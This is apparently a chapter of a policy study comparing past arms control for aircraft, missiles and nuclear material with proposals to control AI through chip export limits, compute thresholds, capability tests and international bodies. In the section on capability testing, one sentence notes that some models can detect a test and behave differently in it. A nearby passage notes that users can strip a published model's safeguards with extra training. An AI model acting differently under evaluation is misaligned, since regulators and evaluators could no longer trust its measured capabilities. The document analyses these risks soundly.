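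The most advanced equipment was harder to obtain. China built jet fighters for decades but depended on Russian engines for many of its best ones well into the 2010s. A supplier could also keep some influence after a sale. The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution and cut off spare parts after it. Iran kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts, but never the whole fleet. These cases suggest that suppliers can limit the quality and size of a rival's air force long after they can no longer prevent it from having one.

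Fuel came closest to an input that one country could deny to another. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Within months Japan went to war, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before its stocks ran out. Denying a great power other inputs it cannot replace could also lead to war. This is a particular concern with advanced chips, because most of them come from Taiwan, which China claims.

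States have slowed the spread of missiles and large drones. Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is a voluntary understanding between exporters, with no inspectors or penalties. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to review smaller systems case by case. The regime helped the United States press Argentina to abandon its Condor II missile, which Egypt and Iraq had helped to develop.

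The Missile Technology Control Regime does not cover crewed aircraft, because its members wanted to go on selling them, so it restricts a missile but not a much larger fighter that carries several tons of bombs. Countries outside the regime could also sell what its members withheld. While the United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, China sold them its own, and in 2020 the United States relaxed its reading of the rules so that American companies could compete. The regime's drafters in 1987 were thinking of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, so the strictest controls do not cover the light, cheap drones that later spread. Iran's Shahed drones can fly well over 1,000 kilometres but carry a warhead of only about 50 kilograms, far below the threshold for those controls.

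### From chip to model

Advanced AI also has a production chain. O'Keefe (2024) reports in *Chips for Peace* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can produce. The chain ends with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. The table's judgements about where control ends are inferences from the history and arguments in this section.

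| Stage | Who holds it | What governments can restrict | Where control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few other firms, mostly American | Sales of finished chips; design software | Other countries train their own designers |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with machines from ASML | Exports of machines; orders from foreign customers | A rival builds comparable machines |
| Data centre | Cloud and AI companies in many countries | Chip sales; rental of computing power | Smuggling, resale and disguised customers |
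| Training | A small number of developers | Access to large groups of chips | Better methods achieve the same result with fewer chips |
| Weights | The developer | Security against theft; publication | Anyone publishes a copy |

The last stage, at which a thief can copy a trained model's weights, has no nuclear counterpart. Copying leaves the original in place and lets the thief make as many further copies as he likes, whereas 25 kilograms of stolen enriched uranium is enough for only about one bomb, and the owner can see that it is missing. The thief also doesn't need the chips used to train the model, although he still needs chips to run it.

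Governments have little experience controlling software exports. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the closest multilateral precedent dates from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools they used to find and fix weaknesses, and the members narrowed it in 2017. The United States went further in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

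### The case for treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They point out that both require intricate manufacturing, and that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that have to be shipped, unlike algorithms and data.

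Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a licence for each sale that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would then check that the chips are where the records place them, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed worn-out chips. Unlike uranium, chips can also help enforce the rules. A chip could estimate which country it is in from the delay of signals to known landmarks, and shut down if it had moved. It could also need regular permission from its supplier to keep working, much as Iran's F-14s needed American parts. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect such features to be perfectly secure.

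O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, borrows more of the treaty's bargain. Members of his proposed agreement would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that did not join. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country acquire computing power and model weights and then leave, which is close to what India did with its Canadian reactor. He admits that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

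*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American chip controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime and proposes building on them with a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty both superpowers worked to stop nuclear weapons spreading to third countries, whereas the chip controls are one leading AI power's attempt to hold back the other. They are more like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, and the paper names COCOM as a model for the early stages of its scheme. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that COCOM delayed its targets' technological development but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology.

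### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn think control over chips is temporary and already incomplete. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to make what they cannot buy, and export controls strengthen those reasons. Slightly less advanced skills are spreading quickly, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. They therefore think controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. They add that if freely available models are good enough for intelligence work, maintenance, logistics and autonomous systems, armed forces will have much less need for large stocks of restricted chips.

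Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept more of the comparison, agreeing that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs and that governments might control who builds the most advanced models. But they object that once a developer has published a model, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some additional training. They also argue that no technical feature separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, whereas bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the contrast, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civil power stations and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and no comparable measurement exists for a model.

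Both articles cite evasion of the chip controls as evidence against them, but how much evasion matters depends on what the controls are for. A state with half the uranium it needs for a bomb has no bomb, and smuggling in the other half would make it a nuclear power, so nuclear controls have to let almost nothing through. A state with half as many chips still has an AI programme, but a smaller or slower one. Chip controls can therefore reduce what a state is able to do even if they miss a good deal of smuggling, but they will never keep a large country from having AI at all.

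### Leaks in the chip controls

The United States introduced controls on chip sales to China in 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips still reached China illegally, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. It uses two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in court cases and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 chips, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second estimates sales inside China from the number of grey-market vendors and the size of their deals.

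Combining the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

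In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* (2026) describes an indictment in which an American officer went to a warehouse in South-East Asia to check a company's servers and found dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and plans to have twenty by the end of 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed it was happening. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips.

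Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing supplied about 24 per cent of China's AI compute in 2026 and smuggled chips about 22 per cent. These percentages are rough, since researchers also disagree about China's total compute.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this kind of remote access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops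 and social networks use. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to make smuggling through those countries harder. Some people in the industry told Mint's reporters that small data centres with only Chinese customers might now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

The US government has itself approved the sale of many advanced chips to China. In late 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Among other conditions, the rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China at half the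 quantity sold for use in the United States. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (2026), the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though the number delivered may be much lower. The number approved exceeds Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, but Epoch counts H100 equivalents and Reuters counts chips.

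The decision to license AI chips for a rival on these terms looks like Britain's sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union, in which a government weighed military risk against export earnings. No nuclear supplier would license bomb-grade uranium for a rival on the same terms. Many buyers want chips for ordinary business, so there will always be a commercial case for selling them.

The controls have nevertheless had an effect, because China cannot yet replace the chips it is denied. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. On these figures, the Western and Taiwanese lead in manufacturing will last for several more years, even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that it is temporary. The forecast assumes that the countries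 supplying memory and chipmaking machines maintain their own restrictions.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Their lag behind the best closed models is a measure of how long a capability stays out of general reach. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in 2025. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

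The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's figure, the lag is closer to eight months. The lag also varies by skill. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch found a lag of about seven months.

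All these estimates are short compared with the decade Pakistan needed after it obtained centrifuge designs. They also depend on a few companies continuing to publish the best open models. If those companies stopped, the lag would grow even if chip controls stayed the same, at least until someone stole or leaked a closed model.

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in hardware. Researchers in both countries put the American lead in models at roughly six months, according to Mint, although Huawei's chip output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Smuggled and rented chips partly explain why the gap in models is smaller, as do published research and the copying of leading models through distillation. The six-month estimates do not show what export controls have achieved, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them.

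### What export controls can delay

The controls mainly target Chinese companies. They are most likely to delay very large training runs and the running of advanced models for millions of users or for huge numbers of AI agents at once, because these need the most chips. This delay could last for years. The German investors' page *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress expected computing rented abroad to provide about half the growth in China's compute in 2027. One of the institute's experts thought the November rule might halve the rented share. If both estimates are right, the rule would remove about a quarter of that year's growth, which would slow Chinese developers noticeably but not stop them.

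Controls can do much less about narrow military systems. The software that guides a drone in its last few hundred metres has to run on a small processor aboard the aircraft, and an armed force could run an open-weight model for planning or intelligence on far fewer chips than a frontier developer needs. China can supply itself with that many chips, and much smaller countries can obtain them with the help of smugglers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes a similar argument about industry, that because open models take less compute to deploy, China can build an advantage on data from its factories even if controls on training succeed.

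Most smaller states could not afford to train a frontier model even without export controls. The controls are a further obstacle for rich ones that might try. A state that only wants to use such a model can wait for an open-weight equivalent, which on present estimates arrives four to eight months later. The same applies to terrorists and criminals, who were never likely to build large data centres. Chip controls affect them only indirectly, by slowing the developers whose open models they would download and by limiting how many copies they can run.

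For these groups, model weights matter more than chips. If the United States and China agreed not to publish models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, their agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely than the present controls do, because both leading powers would gain from keeping the capability from others. It would need the companies' cooperation and good security against theft, and each government would have to trust that the other was not using the agreement to protect its own firms. It would also fail as soon as someone in a third country published a comparable model.

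## Separating civil from military aircraft and AI

A treaty that limits a weapon achieves little if a government can use civilian equipment instead. A state that agrees to keep only 100 bombers but has 300 airliners able to carry bombs still has 400 aircraft it could use for bombing. Negotiators can extend the limit to airliners, which would hurt trade and travel, or leave them alone and accept that a rival may convert them. A government can avoid this dilemma with chip controls if it is willing to hold back a rival's civilian industry too, but the dilemma remains for two governments that both want a civilian AI industry.

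The five main naval powers ran into this problem at the Washington conference of 1921–22. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to give up 68 battleships and battlecruisers, including those under construction, and a committee of experts considered whether aircraft could be limited too. Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), a press cable printed in New Zealand, reported that the experts could not recommend any limit on the number of military aeroplanes because it was impossible to limit the peacetime aeroplanes that a country could easily convert for war. Their report, printed in the American magazine Aviation (1922) in January, covered the numbers, character and use of aircraft. The experts made one exception, for airships, which were few and very large.

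Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, regretted in his report home, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, that the naval treaty restricted the battleship but not "the most formidable enemy" it might face. The treaty's members did promise not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for carrying weapons, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches. A rule like that works when conversion requires visible work in a shipyard, and even after conversion an armed liner could not fight a battleship.

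Because the same governments discussed ships and aircraft in the same weeks, the contrast is good evidence that dual use matters. But dual use was not the only obstacle at Washington. Destroyers are easy to distinguish from merchant ships, yet the treaty did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines. Salmond explains that Britain wanted to abolish submarines, and when that failed, it refused to limit the ships it would need to hunt them.

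### Detection and disclosure

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is "dual use" is little help in judging whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether their makers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, a state needs much closer monitoring to detect cheating.

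The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses. Integration makes monitoring riskier for the state that allows it. Suppose two countries agree to limit armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories. If drones are common, the inspectors will also learn about other military drones, about the factories an enemy would want to bomb in a war, and about commercial secrets.

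Combining the variables gives four predictions.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with restricted inspection, or with each state relying on its own intelligence. Examples: warships, fixed-wing aircraft | A "dead zone" in which almost no agreement works. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

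Civil and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. A 1963 American intelligence estimate said the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were scarcely distinguishable from peaceful work. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how but, according to Vaynman and Volpe, they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

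Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed category over time. By their count, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The result is impressive, but they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. These include motor vehicles, which states rarely tried to limit, and modern biotechnology, where states reached an agreement but could not verify it.

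The most persuasive cases are technologies whose civil and military uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, with inspections because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in its talks on long-range missiles. The purposes of satellites were fairly clear in the 1960s, but a later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

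### Where aircraft and AI belong

Vaynman and Volpe treat civil and military fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart from 1903 to 2020, which is hard to reconcile with what the Washington experts said in 1921. The Farman Goliath, which carried passengers between Paris and London in the early 1920s, was originally designed as a bomber, and French forces later bought a bomber version. By 1990, when a treaty limited combat aircraft in Europe and allowed inspections to count them, a jet fighter had little in common with an airliner. It would be more accurate to say that aircraft, like rockets, became easier to tell apart. Describing them this way would strengthen the theory, since it would explain why limits on aircraft failed in 1921 and succeeded in 1990.

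AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict that it will fall in the dead zone. They expect the evidence of whether an AI system is military or civilian to lie deep inside its code, which governments will refuse to show because so many other weapons and products will use similar code.

One difficulty with this forecast is that the study excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that states have little to gain from limiting these. Yet they expect AI to become a similar enabling technology, so their cases are only indirect evidence about agreements on AI as a whole, though better evidence about particular products. Military drones were easy to tell from civilian ones until about 2006, when cheap commercial models began to spread, and the study places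 both drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone.

AI also has no equivalent of the enrichment level that nuclear inspectors can measure. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one AI model could draft a legal document, a fraudulent email campaign and a protein design on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. (They say an AI model wrote most of that part of their article.) Full access to such a model would let an inspector see what it can do, but not what its owner intends to use it for.

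### The limits on German aircraft

After the First World War, the Allies tried to separate civil from military aircraft by performance. The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, forbade Germany to have an air force and required it to hand over its military aircraft. It did not forbid civil aviation, but it banned the manufacture and import of all aircraft for six months. The Allies extended that ban until May 1922 because they were not satisfied that Germany had surrendered everything.

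Once German factories could build civil aircraft again, the Allies needed a way to recognise military ones. In April 1922 they issued nine rules, usually known as the Definitions. An aeroplane counted as military if it broke any of these limits:

| Feature | Limit for a civil aeroplane |
|---|---|
| Speed at 2,000 metres, fully loaded | 170 km/h |
| Maximum altitude, fully loaded | 4,000 metres |
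| Useful load, including crew and instruments | 600 kg |
| Engine of a single-seat aircraft | 60 horsepower |
| Fuel and oil | 800 × 170 / V grams per horsepower, where V is the speed in km/h |
| Equipment | No armour, weapon mountings or bomb sights; no supercharged engine; no ability to fly without a pilot |

The fuel rule limited how far an aircraft could fly. An engine of the time burned roughly 230 grams of fuel per horsepower per hour. At full power, an aircraft flying at 170 km/h could therefore stay up for about three and a half hours and cover about 590 kilometres. A faster aircraft was allowed less fuel, so it would fly for a shorter time but cover the same distance. Either aircraft could attack a target about 300 kilometres away and return.

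These limits were close to what passenger aircraft could already do. The Junkers F 13, a German airliner of 1919 that carried four passengers, flew at about the maximum permitted speed. Airlines and air forces both wanted aircraft that could carry more, faster and farther. The Allies had therefore limited the qualities that civil designers were trying hardest to improve. Any limit low enough to rule out a useful bomber would soon also rule out a competitive airliner.

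German companies responded by moving work abroad. Junkers built aircraft in Sweden and the Soviet Union, Dornier in Italy and Rohrbach in Denmark, so the Definitions affected German factories more than German expertise. From 1923 Germany also applied the limits to foreign aircraft crossing its territory. This hurt Allied airlines, which wanted routes across central Europe, and gave their governments a commercial reason to compromise.

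The Allies had planned to review the limits every two years, but in the Paris agreement of May 1926 they gave up most of those on civil performance. Germany still could not have military aircraft or fit civil ones for weapons, and had to restrict flying by serving soldiers. By the end of 1932 Heinkel had flown the He 70, a mail and passenger aircraft that could reach about 360 km/h, more than twice the old limit. The Bristol Bulldog, then a standard British fighter, reached about 280 km/h.

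The German army continued military flight training in secret, running a school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from 1925 to 1933 under an arrangement with the Soviet Union. The school used about fifty Fokker fighters bought from the Netherlands and trained roughly 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers. The numbers were small, but the school gave Germany instructors and let it test military aircraft and tactics.

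The Definitions could not have prevented this, because the fighters at Lipetsk were clearly military and Germany hid them. A treaty can therefore define military aircraft perfectly and still fail. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. Their argument is about the treaty in general, and it fits what happened in the air after Hitler announced in 1935 that Germany had an air force. It does not explain why the performance limits had collapsed in 1926, when German civil aviation was mostly operating in the open.

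Civil aviation helped Germany to rearm. The Junkers Ju 52, an airliner that Lufthansa flew from 1932, served as a bomber in the new air force's first years and bombed Republican forces in the Spanish Civil War. It was slow and a poor bomber, and by 1937 German squadrons were replacing it. Civil aviation probably helped more by keeping factories running and engineers and pilots employed than by providing airliners to convert.

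Germany had to accept these limits as a defeated power, so its case is an imperfect guide to a treaty between equals. States that agreed to such limits voluntarily might cheat less, but their airliners would improve just as fast.

### A limit measured in computing operations

Several laws and proposals for AI use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which special rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York also use 10²⁶ in their frontier model laws. These are domestic rules rather than arms control, and the EU law does not apply to purely military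 AI, but supporters of an AI treaty often propose similar thresholds.

A compute threshold has an advantage over the Definitions because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computing a model will need. Inspectors of German aircraft could not measure anything until a design was well advanced.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures what goes into a model, while the Definitions measured what an aircraft could do. A limit of 170 km/h allowed the same speed in 1932 as in 1922. But a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026, because developers keep finding more efficient methods.

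*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated the speed of this improvement from more than 200 results on standard tests of how well models predict text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the fall at about sixfold a year.

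Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, after t years it will be

10²⁶ / rᵗ

The table gives the result after three years and the number of H100 chips needed to do the training in ninety days. Each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

| Fall in compute needed each year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a ninety-day run |
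|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the interval) | 6.8 × 10²³ | 220 |
| Sixfold (Epoch AI) | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

If the compute needed for the capability fell threefold each year, it would drop below even the EU's lower threshold in about two years and one month. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take a little over fifteen months. The figures in the last two rows are also well below 750 H100s, the amount of remote computing at which the American licensing rule of November 2026 begins to apply.

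These figures are rough. The threefold and sixfold estimates differ by a factor of eight after three years, and each is an average that smooths over sudden advances and quiet periods. Predicting text is not a military skill, and the compute needed for one, such as finding flaws in software, could fall faster or more slowly. The calculation also assumes that a developer with little hardware can use the same methods as the leaders, although some of those methods save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones. But it leaves out distillation, which could further reduce the compute needed.

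Compute thresholds also have the problem that made the Definitions fail. When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations, no publicly known model had reached it. Within about two years, several companies had probably passed it with models that people use for writing, programming and homework. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary products, while dangerous capabilities become possible below it.

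### Updating the limit

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can change them. Whether governments should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to prevent a particular capability from spreading should fall as methods improve.

Raising a compute threshold keeps it tolerable, because it then affects only a few companies. It still gives early notice of new capabilities, but it misses models that match last year's frontier with much less compute. Lowering the threshold eventually brings in universities and small companies, many of which can get 150 chips. The Allies faced a similar choice in 1926, when they could either keep a limit that was holding back civil aviation or abandon it.

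A treaty could lower the threshold automatically, say to a third or a sixth of its previous value each year, but the parties would have to guess the rate. If they cut it to a third each year when it should have fallen to a sixth, the threshold after three years would be eight times too high. They could let a technical committee correct the threshold, but each correction would help some countries and companies more than others, and a government that disliked the result could refuse to accept it.

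### Testing what a model can do

Another reply is to limit capabilities directly. Such a treaty would cover any model that could, for example, break into well-defended networks without help, however much compute was used to train it. This approach is closer to the Definitions, which were based on performance, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete.

But a capability test comes after training, by which time someone may have copied the model. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better software tools, more time or some additional training. Some models can detect a test and behave differently in it. A government that wanted to pass could exploit any of these weaknesses, just as a German manufacturer could have fitted a weak engine for an inspection and a stronger one later.

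Capability tests do not separate civil from military AI either. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a foreign army attack it. The ability that makes the model dangerous is also what civilian customers pay for, as with the speed of an airliner. A treaty could require safeguards on models with that ability, but a government could remove the safeguards from its own copy.

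Lamberth and Scharre suggest that some agreements could regulate visible features of weapons, such as size, weight and payload. This would suit large military drones, which have few civilian equivalents. It would be less useful for small ones, because a drone that sprays crops or delivers parcels may be the same size as one that drops grenades.

### Banning a purpose

The 1995 treaty on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It sets no technical limits. Lamberth and Scharre note that it leaves a laser's power unrestricted and has succeeded so far. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and manufacturers can make them more powerful without breaking the treaty.

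A definition based on purpose does not become outdated as technology improves, and it does not restrict civilian products. But the ban on blinding lasers was also helped by the fact that blinding soldiers offered little that armies could not achieve by other means, and that doctors could recognise the injuries if use became widespread. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states would obey a similar ban on a weapon they valued highly.

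German aviation is a harder test. When the Allies dropped the performance limits in 1926, they kept the ban on weapon fittings, a rule that came close to defining military aircraft by their purpose. Civil aviation flourished under this rule, as intended, but it also produced fast, long-range aircraft that Germany could fit with bomb racks once it stopped obeying the treaty. The rule was clear and convenient for airlines, but it gave other countries little protection against a government that later decided to break it.

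A ban based on a military AI system's purpose would work best for narrow systems. States could agree not to build a system specifically designed to attack people without a human decision, and evidence of a violation might include the system's training data, test records and connection to a weapon. A general language model has no such purpose until someone gives it one, but a ban could still cover the further training that adapts the model to pick targets, or the software that connects it to a weapon, without restricting the underlying model.

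How much safety this would provide depends on how long adaptation takes. Germany needed several years after 1933 to build an effective bomber force, even with a strong civil aircraft industry, and its neighbours could see much of what it was doing. An armed force that already had suitable drones and a capable model might need only weeks to combine them, and it could do most of the work indoors.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot limit a technology itself, they may do better to manage how governments use it. Other states would then need to observe only the effects of an action, without inspecting anyone's software. They admit that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

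## International ownership of aviation, atomic energy and AI

If outsiders cannot tell civil aircraft from military ones, governments could hand both to an international owner, so that no state has airliners to turn into bombers. Campaigners proposed international ownership for aviation between the world wars and for atomic energy after 1945, and a few people now propose something similar for AI.

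The campaigns for international ownership of aviation and atomic energy were closely connected. Zaidi argues in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that fear of the bomber laid the foundation for the response to the atomic bomb. His book covers British and American proposals from 1920 to 1950. Their supporters thought that aircraft, and later atomic energy, made a stronger world organisation both necessary and possible, and they trusted internationally minded officials, aviators and engineers to run it. They did not want to ban either technology, and they expected the organisation to be armed and to use its bombers against aggressors. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that plans for keeping world order from the air drew on empires' experience of controlling distant territories.

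### Geneva, 1932 to 1934

About sixty governments attended the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. Under the boldest schemes of the time, as summarised in *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), states would give their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would run an airline, as well as an air force to enforce international law and police arms control.

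Each of the main governments wanted only some of this. France, which feared a German recovery, went furthest. In February 1932 it proposed reserving heavy bombers for the League and putting large civil aircraft under international control, and in November it added a plan for a permanent international air force. President Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers, but the United States was not a member of the League and did not want to hand over its airlines. Germany, which still officially had no air force, wanted other countries to give up theirs. It also had one of Europe's largest airlines and opposed international control of civil aviation.

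Britain was divided. Its draft treaty of March 1933 would have prohibited bombing from the air except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain wanted the exception because the Royal Air Force used bombers to control parts of the empire. The draft capped the largest air forces at 500 aircraft each. It left complete abolition of military aircraft for later study, and made abolition conditional on finding an effective way to supervise civil aviation.

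Nobody found a way to keep civil and military aircraft apart, and the Allies' 1922 definitions had already failed to do so in Germany. International ownership would have solved this problem, but it raised the question of who would command the League's aircraft. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, many early proposals for a global force really meant particular countries' armed services, often the proposer's own, flying under an international flag. *The Economist* called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming" in February 1933 but was wary of French ambitions.

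Germany left the conference in October 1933, nine months after Hitler took power, and the conference broke up the following June without a treaty. Hitler's rearmament would probably have wrecked any agreement. But the governments had already negotiated for a year and a half without agreeing, so he was not the only reason the air proposals failed.

### What survived in 1944

*Silicon Sovereigns* describes how the Soviet delegation revived the idea of an international air force in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, where the Allies were planning the United Nations. Under the compromise they reached, members would make national forces available to the Security Council through special agreements. Under Article 45 of the UN Charter, members are also to keep air force contingents ready for urgent international action. No member has concluded one of these agreements, and the United Nations has no air force.

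Civil aviation had its own conference in Chicago in November and December 1944. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority should own and operate the aircraft on the world's main routes. Britain wanted a body with power over routes and the number of flights. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to compete freely, so it would accept little more than a technical body.

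The resulting Chicago Convention begins by confirming each state's complete sovereignty over its own airspace. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. A government that cannot meet a standard must notify ICAO. Other members are obliged to recognise its certificates only if those certificates meet the minimum standards. This gives governments a commercial reason to comply, since their airlines need to land abroad.

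The convention does not apply to military aircraft, except that they need permission to fly over another country and must fly with due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members added one rule on the use of weapons, which is that states must refrain from using them against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO has been very successful, and nearly every country belongs to it, but it has never limited the size or equipment of an air force. The ICAO model that Horowitz and Kahn prefer is therefore a good argument for common civil standards on AI but only a weak one for arms control.

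### The plans of 1946

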